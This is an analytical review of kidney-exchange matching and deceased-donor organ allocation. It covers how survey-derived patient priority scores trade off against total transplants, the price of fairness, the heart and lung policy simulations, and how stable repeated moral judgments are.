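Equal-weight matching and score-based tie-breaking each matched about 61.7% of the pairs that entered the simulated pool, averaged over 20 runs of each algorithm. The paper gives no confidence interval or statistical test for this average, and does not report how much the overall rate varied between runs. The box plots show variation only within profiles.

A rough calculation shows how large a loss the comparison could have missed. Suppose every pair has a 61.7% chance of a match, independently of the others. The average difference between two sets of 20 runs would then vary by chance, and the amount depends on how many pairs enter in each run. Freedman and colleagues don't report that number, so this table tries three:

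| Pairs entering in five years | 95% margin for the difference in match rates | As a share of all matches | Matches per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±2.1 percentage points | 3.5% | 4 |
| 1,000 | ±1.0 | 1.5% | 10 |
| 5,000 | ±0.4 | 0.7% | 21 |

With 1,000 pairs, the priorities could have reduced the number of matches by ten over five years, or two a year, and the two averages could still have been equal. Exchanges match patients in twos and threes, which makes the totals vary more than this calculation assumes, so the real margins may be wider. The simulations make a large loss very unlikely. If the priorities had reduced the number of matches by a tenth, the match rate would have fallen by about six percentage points, and 20 runs would have shown the drop even in a small pool. In Freedman's follow-up, with 50 runs per algorithm, the match rate was also about 62% under both rules.

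#### Why the total barely changed

Profiles in the simulator were probably independent of medical facts. If so, a patient's score doesn't predict how easily the exchange could match that patient later. For future rounds, choosing the patient with the higher score is then much the same as choosing at random, so we should expect both rules to produce about the same number of transplants. There may be a small difference, because patients with low scores accumulate in the pool and the rule therefore favours recent arrivals.

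Choices based on medical facts do change the total number of transplants over the long run. Barkel and colleagues describe a 2012 study that gave each type of pair or non-directed donor a "potential", an estimate of what it could contribute to later rounds. The algorithm then maximized the number of transplants minus the potentials it used up. For example, a non-directed donor with type O blood has a high potential, so the algorithm saved such donors for exchanges that helped several hard-to-match patients. Twenty potentials, one for each combination of blood types, were enough to raise the total significantly in simulations. In a 2024 study of the Canadian programme, a method with 80 potentials, which also reflected tissue type, likewise outperformed round-by-round matching.

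In a real pool, the survey scores would be related to patients' chances of a later match, because older patients tend to be more sensitized and less able to wait. Suppose a new pair can swap with either a 30-year-old's pair or a 70-year-old's. If passed over, the 30-year-old has a 60% chance of a later match and the 70-year-old has a 40% chance. (Both figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that a later match takes nobody else's place.) If the exchange chose by coin toss, there would be an average of 0.5 later matches. If it used the scores, it would always choose the 30-year-old, and the average would be 0.4.

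Each such tie would therefore reduce the total by a tenth of a transplant. If there were one tie for every ten transplants, the total would fall by 1%. The Duke simulator could not have produced this loss if it assigned profiles independently, and even if it did produce the loss, 20 runs might have been too few to detect it.

Simulated totals can also depend on other modelling choices. Barkel and colleagues describe a dispute over chains that a bridge donor continues from one matching run to the next. One team found in simulations that such chains reduced the total number of transplants, because bridge donors sometimes back out, while another team found that the chains increased it. The two teams discussed the conflict in print and suggested that it probably came from differences in their set-ups.

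### When high scores outweigh numbers

The four-pair pool from earlier shows what could happen without the constraint. Pair W can either join a three-way cycle with Y and Z or swap with X. W's patient gets a kidney either way, so the choice is between X's patient, who has profile 1, and the patients in Y and Z, who have profiles 2 and 3.

With the original scores, X's patient counts for 1.000 and the other two together count for 0.103 + 0.236 = 0.339. An algorithm that maximized the total score would therefore choose the swap, which produces one fewer transplant. With the near-equal weights from the third experiment, X's patient counts for 1 and the other two together count for 1.997, so the algorithm would choose the cycle of three.

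Freedman and colleagues also mention the possibility of taking the square root of each score, and expect it to make almost no difference. That is reasonable as long as the weights only break ties. Without the constraint, it would greatly change how many patients one person can outweigh:

| Weights | X's patient | Y's and Z's patients together | Transplants in the chosen cycle | Profile 8 patients equal to one profile 1 patient |
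|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1 | 0.339 | 2 | about 361 |
| Square roots of the scores | 1 | 0.807 | 2 | about 19 |
| Near-equal weights | 1 | 1.997 | 3 | about 1 |

All three sets of weights rank the profiles in the same order. The figure of 361 is profile 1's score divided by profile 8's (1 / 0.00277). If all 277 patients in the British run of February 2020 had been 70-year-olds who drank heavily and had had cancer, their combined score would have been lower than that of one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks.

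The ratio of 361 reflects the odds of choosing one patient over the other and does not measure how much each patient matters. An exchange that dropped the constraint would therefore need new data to set the size of the weights.

In practice, a limit on the length of cycles and chains prevents the algorithm from helping one patient instead of hundreds, but smaller losses could still be serious. Suppose a non-directed donor can either give to a patient with profile 1, whose own donor suits nobody else in the pool, or start a chain of four patients with profile 3. The four patients' scores add up to 0.945, which is less than the one patient's score, so the unconstrained algorithm would help the one instead of the four. The American programme's limit of four matches per chain segment would allow this choice.

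#### Adding the score to a base value

An exchange could limit such trades by giving every transplant a base value and adding a bonus for the score, as the American programme does with its 100 base points. Suppose the bonus is S points multiplied by the patient's score. In the four-pair pool, X's patient would be worth 100 + S points, and the other two together would be worth 200 + 0.339S. The algorithm would choose X's patient over the other two only if S were more than about 151.

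If S is below 100, one patient can never outweigh two. In larger groups, a smaller S is enough for fewer patients to outweigh more, because the differences in their bonuses add up. With S at 60, for instance, two patients with profile 1 would be worth 320 points and three with profile 8 about 300.5. S would therefore determine when the exchange gives up a transplant, but the survey does not show when it should.

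#### Planned and completed transplants

The constraint protects the number of planned transplants, but some of those may not go ahead. If each transplant in the four-pair pool has an independent 50% chance of passing the final checks, and one failure stops the whole cycle, the cycle of three produces 3 × 0.125 = 0.375 transplants on average, while the swap produces 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The constraint would reduce the expected number of completed transplants by forcing the algorithm to choose the longer cycle.

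The two options break even at a success rate of two-thirds, slightly below the recent British rate of about 69%. A fallback would also change the result. If Z drops out, W's and Y's blood types would still allow them to swap with each other, provided antibodies don't prevent it. With that fallback, the cycle of three would produce an average of 0.75 transplants at the 50% rate. Freedman and colleagues do not mention fallbacks in their simulator, so long cycles may have been riskier in it than they would be in an exchange that rearranges swaps after a dropout.

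### The price of fairness

Researchers have studied trades between priority and numbers more directly in work on highly sensitized patients. An exchange that only maximizes transplants may pass over these patients repeatedly. The usual measure of what it costs to help them is the price of fairness, which Bertsimas and others defined in 2011 for resource allocation in general:

> price of fairness = (u(M*) − u(M_f)) / u(M*)

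Here M* is the most efficient matching, M_f is the matching the fair rule chooses, and u is the total benefit, usually the number of transplants. In the four-pair pool, choosing the swap has a price of (3 − 2) / 3, or one-third. Score-based tie-breaking has a price of zero in every round when measured by planned matches.

#### Large pools

In *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (2014), Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm adapted the measure to kidney exchange. They showed that in a very large pool without non-directed donors, putting highly sensitized patients first reduces the number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6%. Their result uses a random graph model, which randomly assigns the pairs' blood types and randomly rules out some otherwise compatible transplants because of tissue type.

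The loss is small because such a pool offers many alternatives. If one type A patient cannot accept a kidney, another probably can, so the exchange can usually match a sensitized patient in place of an easier-to-match patient with the same blood type. Gao (2019), in *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange*, goes through the blood types and finds that this fails only for sensitized type O patients whose donors are type AB. Matching one of them means replacing a cycle of three with a swap, or two swaps with a cycle of three, and either change loses one transplant.

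The first of these changes is the same as the choice in the four-pair pool, where X has a type O patient and a type AB donor. Few pairs have this combination because type AB is rare, but the scores could favour patients in any blood group.

McElfresh and Dickerson (2017) extended the model to chains in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*. They proved that chains do not raise the upper limit of 2/33 on the share of transplants lost, even though non-directed donors create more ways to reach sensitized patients at other people's expense. They also proved that no transplants are lost once there is more than one non-directed donor for every eight pairs. The British run of February 2020 was not far below that level, with 29 non-directed donors and 299 pairs.

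#### Worst cases in sparse pools

Real pools have far fewer arrows than the model assumes, and the same paper shows that priorities can then greatly reduce the number of transplants. McElfresh and Dickerson examined two earlier rules. One requires the exchange to achieve at least a chosen fraction of the greatest possible benefit for highly sensitized patients. The other multiplies the weight of every transplant to such a patient by 1 + γ, where policymakers choose γ.

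Under either rule, if cycles can include up to L pairs, some pools lose at least (L − 2) / L of the maximum number of transplants, though the weighted rule needs γ to be at least L − 1. With a limit of three pairs, this share is one-third, as in the four-pair pool. If chains can include up to R transplants, the corresponding share is (R − 1) / R, which is 95% for R = 20 and 75% for R = 4, as in the chain example above, where one patient displaces four.

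The weighted rule resembles the Duke scores without the constraint, because both let one patient count several times as much as another. McElfresh and Dickerson show that with no limit on chain length, the price of fairness can reach γ / (γ + 1). A patient with profile 1 counts 361 times as much as one with profile 8, so γ would be 360 and the price could reach 99.7%. That would require a non-directed donor to choose between one patient with profile 1 and a chain of 360 with profile 8, which will never happen in practice. But the formula shows why the size of the weights matters so much without the constraint.

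### Rules that limit the loss

McElfresh and Dickerson proposed a rule that helps sensitized patients only up to a certain cost. Policymakers choose a threshold, Δ. If u_H is the benefit to highly sensitized patients and u_L the benefit to everyone else, the rule values a matching as follows:

> u_L + u_H − Δ, if u_L is more than Δ above u_H
>
> 2u_H, if the two differ by at most Δ
>
> u_L + u_H + Δ, if u_H is more than Δ above u_L

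Suppose the largest possible matching has 50 transplants, 20 of them for highly sensitized patients, and Δ is 5. The two groups differ by 10, which is more than Δ, so this matching has a value of 50 − 5 = 45. An alternative has 47 transplants, 23 of them for sensitized patients. The groups differ by one, which is less than Δ, so its value is 2 × 23 = 46, and the rule chooses it. Three more sensitized patients and six fewer other patients receive a kidney, for three fewer transplants overall. If the alternative had 22 patients from each group, its value would be 44 and the rule would keep the larger matching.

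In this example, the loss is at most 2Δ / 50, or 20%. This limit makes the loss predictable, but the rule doesn't guarantee any benefit to sensitized patients. If the efficient matching heavily favours the other group and no matching within that limit comes close to balance, the priority has no effect.

#### Results from real pools

McElfresh and Dickerson compared the three rules on 314 pools from the UNOS exchange, collected between 2010 and 2016. They limited cycles to three pairs, tried several limits on chain length, and varied the chance that each transplant would succeed from 10% to 100%. Their algorithm maximized the expected number of transplants, taking failures into account.

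The two earlier rules greatly reduced the number of transplants in some of the real pools, even with the weakest priorities tested, and especially when planned transplants often failed. Matchings that favour sensitized patients often use longer cycles and chains to reach them. A long cycle's expected benefit falls quickly as failures become more common, so these matchings lose more transplants than their planned size suggests.

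With Δ set to a tenth of the efficient total, the capped rule kept the loss within its guaranteed limit of 20%. But when the success rate was low, it achieved nothing for highly sensitized patients in the worst case. The rule that guaranteed those patients a fraction of the possible benefit always delivered it, but did not limit the loss to the total. An exchange can therefore guarantee a group a minimum benefit or limit the total loss, and McElfresh and Dickerson leave that choice to policymakers.

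Tests also covered artificial pools generated from the real data. These had more arrows than the real pools, and the worst-case loss of transplants was small, as the theory predicts. The Duke simulator also used an artificial pool. If that pool was similarly dense, the simulator could have understated how many transplants a real exchange would lose by putting the scores ahead of the number of transplants.

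#### A budget for priorities

*Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh, Bidkhori and Dickerson, 2018) describes a related way to limit the loss, in which the exchange caps the total extra weight it can add to transplants for patients with priority. If every transplant counts 1 before the extras, and the extras are all positive and add up to at most 5, the chosen matching can have at most five fewer transplants than the largest one, because the extras can't make up for losing more than five.

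Such a budget could also be applied to survey scores. The original scores contain no base value for a transplant, so the exchange would have to add one and then decide how much of the budget to allot to each profile. McElfresh and colleagues suggest combining their methods with human judgments like those in the Duke study to handle uncertainty in the weights that a committee sets. Their approach would look for a matching that does reasonably well across a range of plausible weights.

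### Losses from other priorities

The priorities in the work on sensitized patients favour people who are hard to match. A few studies cover priorities based on other facts about patients, so they are more comparable to the Duke profiles.

#### Equal chances across racial groups

Zhang, Dai and Li (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, considered a rule that gives racial groups similar chances of a match. The rule compares patients with the same level of sensitization, so it does not remove differences that come from sensitization. The exchange chooses among matchings by lottery and sets the odds so that the groups' average chances differ by no more than a fixed amount.

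Zhang and colleagues concluded that this rule typically reduces transplants by less than 1% in large pools. They based this on two examples with American blood-type frequencies. With 80% white and 20% African American pairs, the loss fell to zero as the pool grew. With 90% white and 10% Asian American pairs, it was below 1%, and zero at most of the sensitization levels they considered.

Their simulations of smaller pools showed larger losses. Each pool had 100 pairs, 80 white and 20 non-white, with no chains and at most three pairs in a cycle. A loose version of the rule reduced the total benefit by about 0.7%, while a strict version reduced it by about 6.3%, or roughly one transplant in 16. The loose version allowed a gap of 25 percentage points between the chances of highly sensitized white and non-white patients, because each pool had only two such non-white patients. The strict version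 allowed a gap of about six points. The figure of "below 1%" therefore understates the loss from a strict rule in a pool of this size.

Another result in the same paper is more relevant to the Duke profiles. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a large pool, an exchange program can put one group ahead of another and lose almost no transplants if the two groups' pairs have the same blood types and sensitization. For example, it could match young type O patients whose own donors are type A before older patients in the same position. A large pool contains enough possible swaps to replace one patient with another without losing a transplant.

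This supports the Duke group's finding that priorities can greatly change who gets a kidney while hardly changing the total number of transplants. It does not cover the four-pair pool without the constraint, where the scores would put a type O patient with a type AB donor ahead of two patients in pairs with other blood types. Those pairs aren't simply interchangeable.

#### Urgency

Gao compared a rule that matches as many highly sensitized patients as possible with one that matches as many critically ill patients as possible. Rather than transplants, Gao counted losses, which are patients who leave the pool for good because they die or become too ill. The model follows the pool over repeated rounds, in which some waiting patients become critical and critical patients are more likely to be lost.

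Using American data, Gao calculated that favouring critical patients would reduce losses by up to 9.18% after ten rounds. No simulation tested this figure, and it depends on rough estimates, such as a 35% chance of losing a critical patient in each round and a 25% chance for other patients. Gao got the figure by subtracting an upper limit on one rule's losses from an upper limit on the other's. The true difference could be larger or smaller, because either rule's losses might fall well below its limit.

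The paper is still useful because it measures a harm that the number of transplants doesn't capture. Two rules can produce the same number of transplants but different numbers of deaths among waiting patients. Freedman and colleagues report the share of pairs matched, but not how many patients left the pool without a kidney, or why. Their respondents favoured healthy patients, so a rule based on the scores could conflict with one based on urgency.

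#### Years of healthy life

Barkel and colleagues describe a 2022 study for the Dutch national programme that may be the closest comparison. It replaced the programme's first objective with the total number of quality-adjusted life-years, which combine how long patients live after a transplant with how well they live. On Dutch data, this change reduced the number of transplants by at most one a year and significantly increased the number of quality-adjusted life-years.

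Unlike the Duke rule, this objective could give up a transplant to provide a greater benefit to someone else. The small loss suggests that relaxing the constraint need not sacrifice many transplants if the weights are moderate. But life-years measure an amount of benefit, so adding them up across patients makes sense. A patient who would gain 15 good years counts three times as much as one who would gain five, not 361 times as much.

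The trade-off has been clearer for other objectives. In a 2021 study that Barkel and colleagues also describe, putting more emphasis on short waiting times considerably reduced the average wait but led to fewer transplants.

#### Objectives set by experts

*FutureMatch*, the 2015 framework whose tools the Duke group used for its simulator, also combined human values with matching over time. It took its objectives from experts rather than a public survey, and it incorporated the earlier work on the price of fairness. An exchange could in principle give such a framework an objective based on survey scores. The framework would then have to weigh helping a high-scoring patient today against helping others later, which the Duke algorithm does not do.

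### Why these figures do not apply directly to survey rankings

None of these estimates shows how many transplants would be lost by using the Duke scores without the constraint. Most concern highly sensitized patients, and favouring them reduces the number of transplants because so few donors suit them. To reach one, an exchange may have to use a long chain or break up several easier matches. Healthy 30-year-olds are not generally this hard to match, and the exchange could often favour one by replacing another patient with the same blood type, which suggests that fewer transplants would be lost.

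The survey scores could also reduce the number of transplants more, because they differ so much. In the work on sensitized patients, policymakers choose how much extra weight to give one group. The survey produces eight weights, with ratios of up to 361, that apply to every patient in the pool. With these weights, an unconstrained algorithm would match one patient with profile 1 instead of a few others whenever it had to choose, so fewer patients would receive transplants.

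Zhang and colleagues cite the Duke study among methods for helping highly sensitized patients, although its survey didn't include sensitization as an attribute. In their simulations, they adopt the study's rule of never reducing the total number of transplants, and use it to choose the matching that includes the largest number of highly sensitized patients. The rule works equally well for priorities based on the survey or on sensitization, but a loss measured for one group of patients can't be assumed for another.

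The number of transplants lost to the priorities is missing, but it would be straightforward to measure. Researchers could run the Duke simulator with a base value for every transplant, raise the bonus for the scores step by step, and count the completed transplants at each level, with the same pairs arriving in every run. Repeating the test on real pools, where each age and sensitization level come from the same patient, would show whether the artificial pool had understated the loss.

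## Elicited priorities in simulations of deceased-donor organs

Unlike the Duke group, researchers studying deceased-donor organs have let people's stated priorities affect total outcomes. Each time one of these organs becomes available, a national policy ranks the patients on a waiting list, and the organ goes to the first patient whose hospital accepts it.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, including *FutureMatch* co-author Tuomas Sandholm, designed a heart allocation policy around survey answers in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026). They criticize earlier surveys, including the Duke one, for asking people to judge individual allocation decisions. They think people should instead say what they want the whole system to achieve, and an algorithm should then work out whom to prioritize.

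### Choosing between two heart policies

The 26 people who completed the survey came from academic communities. Fourteen had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. The researchers excluded another 22 people, who quit after an average of about eight questions. The researchers note that 26 is comparable to the number of large heart transplant centres in the country, but the respondents did not represent those centres.

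Each question described two imaginary policies in terms of six outcomes, and respondents chose a policy or answered "too close to call". In one example, Option B had 692 fewer deaths a year than Option A but 95 fewer transplants.

The researchers assumed that each person scores a policy by adding up its outcomes:

> u(x) = Σ w_k x_k

Here x_k is outcome k, rescaled so its range has length 1, and w_k is how much the person cares about it. The six weights sum to 1. The software starts with every possible set of weights, and each answer rules out those that would have led to a different choice. The next question cuts through the middle of the remaining sets. If 30 questions don't settle the weights closely enough, the software switches to a second procedure that is guaranteed to reach the chosen precision. Respondents needed 40 questions on average.

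The researchers then averaged everyone's weights. The last column below applies those averages to the example, using the ranges in the paper's appendix:

| Outcome | Option A | Option B | Range | Average weight | Effect on B's score relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 | 5–22 | 0.37 | +0.015 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% | 50–100% | 0.28 | +0.078 |
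| Patients transplanted within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 40–100% | 0.12 | −0.004 |
| Transplant rate, patients from deprived areas | 62.6% | 57.2% | 20–80% | 0.09 | −0.008 |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 26.0% | 26.8% | 20–80% | 0.10 | +0.001 |
| Miles a heart travels | 854 | 805 | 0–1,000 | 0.04 | +0.002 |

Option B scores about 0.084 higher, almost entirely because more patients survive the wait. Under these weights, one percentage point of survival adds 0.0056 to the score and one point of the transplant rate adds 0.002, so the average respondent would give up as many as 2.8 points of the transplant rate for one point of survival.

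Respondents disagreed a lot about these weights. The weight for survival averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the weight for hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Averaging the weights is equivalent to maximizing the respondents' total utility, and the researchers acknowledge that the weights could be combined in other ways.

To test the fitted weights, the researchers asked each respondent ten more random questions. The weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding those that were too close to call. Freedman's sampled weights were never tested this way. The researchers also gave language models the earlier answers and explanations of the 13 people who had explained their choices. None of the models predicted those people's remaining answers better than the simple sum did.

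The survey's yearly counts, however, seem to apply both the death rate and the transplant rate to the same 5,000 or so patients. This gives Option A 3,857 transplants and 2,324 deaths, together more than the number of patients. The researchers define the survival rate only for patients who don't receive a transplant, so Option A should have about 530 deaths and Option B about 400, a difference of 130 instead of 692. If other questions used the same conversion, respondents may have given survival too much weight.

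### Simulated heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights as the objective for a new policy. When a heart becomes available, the policy scores each compatible patient by the predicted life-years gained plus a correction for the other five outcomes. A neural network learned the corrections from US records for January to March 2019 by imitating an optimizer that was given the future arrivals of donors and patients.

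The researchers tested the policy on records from April to December 2019. They compared it with the current US policy, which sorts patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance, and with a "greedy" policy that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life-years. The last column shows what an optimizer with perfect foresight could have achieved.

| Outcome | Current policy | Greedy | Survey-based | Perfect foresight |
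|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Patients transplanted within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, deprived areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles a heart travels | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
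| Score under the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

Respondents gave survival on the waiting list the second-highest weight, but it differed by at most 0.3 percentage points across the four simulated policies. The options in the example question differed by 14 points. The researchers asked about hypothetical policies so that they could reuse the weights as medicine and the donor supply change. As a result, respondents weighed larger gains in survival than any of the simulated policies could produce.

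About nine-tenths of the survey-based policy's gain over the current policy comes from life-years, which more than doubled. The life-years are predictions from statistical models, and the simulator appears to use the same predictions to choose patients and to measure the benefit. If a model overestimates a patient's gain, the greedy and survey-based policies are more likely to choose that patient, and the simulator counts the overestimate as a benefit. The current policy ignores the predictions, so the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement.

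The survey's effect is clearer in a comparison with the greedy policy. The survey-based policy produced only 0.11 fewer life-years per heart, while its transplant rate was 5.4 points higher for patients from deprived areas and 3.3 points higher for hard-to-match patients. As in the kidney exchange simulations, the priorities changed who received an organ much more than they changed the main total.

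The researchers emphasize that the current policy achieves 66% of the best possible score and their survey-based policy achieves 95%. But these percentages depend on where each scale starts. Adding 1 to every score would raise the current policy's figure to 89% without changing the order of the policies. The survey-based policy closes about 84% of the gap between the current policy and perfect foresight, and the greedy policy, which uses no survey answers, closes about 77%. These shares don't depend on where the scale starts.

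### How US lung policy got its weights

US lung policy has changed in practice, not only in simulations. In 2018, the OPTN decided to replace its priority groups with "continuous distribution", which ranks all candidates by a single score. Under the old system, a patient just outside a distance boundary could lose a lung to a less urgent patient inside it. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* (2024), Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues from MIT, UNOS and New York University describe how they helped design the new lung policy.

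A candidate's score is a weighted sum:

> score = Σ λ_m a_m

Each a_m rates the candidate from 0 to 1 on an attribute such as medical urgency, and λ_m is that attribute's weight. If distance has a weight of 10% and urgency has a weight of 25%, for example, the largest possible advantage in distance adds 0.10 to a score. An urgency rating 0.4 higher would offset that advantage for a more distant patient.

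The OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process to gather the transplant community's priorities. Participants decide which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, matters more for ranking candidates, all else being equal. Anyone can take part, according to the OPTN text that Zilberstein and colleagues quote. The questions don't include particular patients or results, so someone who puts urgency ahead of distance doesn't learn how many deaths that would prevent or how much farther the lungs would travel.

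Papalexopoulos and colleagues gave the lung committee a way to see how different weights would affect outcomes. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and ran each one 20 times in the official simulator, which allocated 3,326 lungs among 6,546 candidates from 2009 to 2011. They then fitted simple formulas that predict 47 outcomes from the weights. An optimizer can search these formulas in seconds, so the committee could ask, for instance, which weights would lead to the fewest deaths while keeping the median travel distance below a set limit.

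Repeating that question for different distances produced a trade-off curve. Lowering the weight on distance reduced deaths on the waiting list, but once the weight fell below about 10%, each further reduction in deaths required lungs to travel much farther. At a weight of about 10%, the median lung travelled about 175 nautical miles. Every policy on the curve gave children's priority a weight of 20% and kept differences in transplant rates between blood types and height groups from growing.

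The team also looked for the smallest weight that would protect children's access in the worst case. An informal UNOS analysis had suggested 30%, but the simulations showed little further benefit above 15% to 20%.

The committee proposed these weights, and the policy took effect on 9 March 2023:

| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 25% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25% |
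| Under 18 | 20% |
| Biological disadvantages (blood type, height, sensitization) | 15% |
| Efficient placement (mainly distance) | 10% |
| Previous living donor | 5% |

The simulations informed the weights for children, biological disadvantages and placement, which make up 45% of the total. A trade-off curve shows where preventing another death starts to require much longer journeys. To set a weight, the committee still had to decide whether those journeys were worth it.

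#### Projected and actual effects

The weights had a large effect on waiting-list deaths in two sets of simulations. In the team's simulations, the new policy reduced these deaths by about 20%, or 118 over two years. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which maintains the official simulator, used data on more recent patients and projected a reduction of about 40%, or 175 deaths over two years.

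The SRTR also projected that transplant rates would rise considerably for children and modestly for candidates aged 18 to 49, but fall for those 65 and older. It projected an increase for Latino candidates and a decrease for white candidates. The formula doesn't penalize older age, so the drop among older candidates probably comes from the weight on survival after a transplant.

Krynychka and Hartwig (2026) report in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* that early analyses of the real policy show higher transplant rates. This is consistent with the projections, but transplant rates can also rise for other reasons, such as more donors.

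Simulations can also miss changes in how hospitals behave. Papalexopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the lung simulator assumes hospitals will accept and decline offers as they did under the old policy. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) raises a related concern about hearts, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a treatment moves patients up the list, doctors have a reason to use it more often, and a simulator that replays old records won't show any resulting increase.

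### The unfinished policy for deceased-donor kidneys

The OPTN began a similar redesign for deceased donors' kidneys and pancreases in summer 2020. The public could compare attributes in an online exercise until 23 March 2022, according to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. The SRTR then simulated possible policies in two rounds, which it reported in October 2022 and July 2023. HRSA's *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution* explains that the first round tested extreme policies and the second tested more refined ones.

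In September 2023, the OPTN's board told the committees to consider how any new policy would affect how many donated kidneys are never transplanted. The committees asked the SRTR whether it could model this, and it reported back in November 2024. HRSA's page on the project lists no formal policy proposal.

HRSA's *Modernization in Action* announced a pause in all new policy work on continuous distribution so that the OPTN could address allocation out of sequence, in which organs go to patients ahead of others who rank higher on the list. The pause will last until the OPTN has corrected the problem, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review*. Research on the design has continued, and *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) extends the MIT and UNOS work to kidneys.

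### Comparing patients and comparing outcomes

The Duke survey asked people to choose between two patients, so its results can't show how many transplants people would give up to help the patients they favour. A survey could measure this by having people choose between policies with different outcomes. For example, policy A might match 620 of 1,000 patients, with the same rate for every profile, while policy B matches 610, including 90% of those with profile 1 and 50% of those with profile 8. Anyone who chose policy B would be accepting ten fewer transplants. An exchange could use answers to a range of such questions to set the size of the bonus it adds to each transplant's base value.

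Zilberstein and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Vayanos and others that asked people to compare only kidney exchange policies that a simulator had shown to be feasible. This avoids asking about impossible trade-offs, but the answers may be harder to reuse when the set of feasible policies changes.

However, questions about outcomes can hide trade-offs between patients. The heart survey listed no results by age. Younger patients often have more years to gain from a transplant, so respondents who favoured life-years may have been favouring the young without realizing it. Duke respondents who chose a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old knew they were favouring the younger patient. People may also object to a reason for giving someone priority, whatever the results. A respondent who thinks drinking should never count cannot express this by choosing between totals.

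An exchange could use both kinds of question. Comparisons between patients could help decide which attributes should count, and comparisons between outcomes could determine how many transplants, if any, the exchange should give up to prioritize patients by those attributes.

The heart and lung results can't show how many transplants that would be, because a waiting list has no cycles or chains. A donor heart goes to one person, so giving it to one patient instead of another still produces one transplant. But in the four-pair kidney exchange pool, choosing the patient with profile 1 leaves two others without a transplant. On a waiting list, priorities mainly affect how long recipients live, who dies waiting and which groups receive organs. They reduce the number of transplants mainly when they cause more organs to go unused, which was the OPTN board's worry.

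Another difference is that a transplant from a heart waiting list does not change the supply of future hearts, whereas matching a patient in a kidney exchange also removes that patient's donor from the pool. Pairs that needed that donor may then wait longer.

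## Whether the survey answers are stable enough to rank patients

The Duke researchers asked each respondent about each pair of patients only once, so an answer may reflect a passing mood or a guess rather than a settled view. Such errors matter because the order of the profiles largely determines who gets a kidney.

Profile 2 (a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily) ranks just above profile 5 (a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks). If the eight profiles are equally common and five patients compete for a place, a patient with profile 2 gets it 14% of the time and one with profile 5 gets it 6% of the time. If the survey put these two profiles in the wrong order, the percentages should be swapped. The exchange would match the same number of patients in that round either way, so nobody could detect the mistake from the total.

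The top and bottom of the ranking are more stable than the middle. The pairs on which respondents largely agreed are enough to put profile 1 first and profile 8 last, but the order of the profiles in between depends on the nine pairs that involved a trade-off.

### Repeating the question over two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original kidney study, tested how consistently people answer such questions. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked them to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed only participants who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 people in the smaller study and 52 in the larger.

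Six pairs came up in every session. The researchers varied the order of the attributes and which patient appeared on the left, so that people would be less likely to recognize the pairs. They designed three pairs in each study to be easy and three to divide opinion. For each person and pair, they then counted how often the person departed from the choice they made most often. In the second study, patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years waiting, expected working hours and obesity:

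| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Answers against the person's usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 1.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Divisive 1 | 63.2% | 14.2% |
| Divisive 2 | 52.9% | 13.6% |
| Divisive 3 | 71.9% | 12.1% |

Only one of the first study's pairs was divisive, and people departed from their usual choice on it about 10% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%, which is higher than the figures for the individual pairs. Some people were much more consistent than others. Five of the 52 participants in the second study never changed an answer to a repeated pair, while some split their answers to a divisive pair evenly.

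Haste does not seem to explain the changes. Leaving out quick answers did not make the rest more stable, and answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer on average (13.7 seconds for the most evenly divided pair, compared with 9.1 for other answers). The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the changes either, since the patients in one of the easy pairs differed on all five attributes.

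The best predictor of inconsistent answers was a small difference between the two patients' scores under the person's own priorities. Boerstler and colleagues calculated these scores using weights they estimated for each person. However, they fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, so inconsistent answers may have pulled the two scores together.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. But models fitted to an imaginary person who always followed the same rules agreed on only about 88%, because 60 answers are too few to determine a person's rules precisely. Changes in judgment therefore account for perhaps eight of the 20 points of disagreement.

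Models of different people agreed on about 74% of pairs, which the researchers found surprisingly close to the figure for a single person. But they fitted each of these models to all of a person's sessions, which makes the models more precise. The comparison therefore probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

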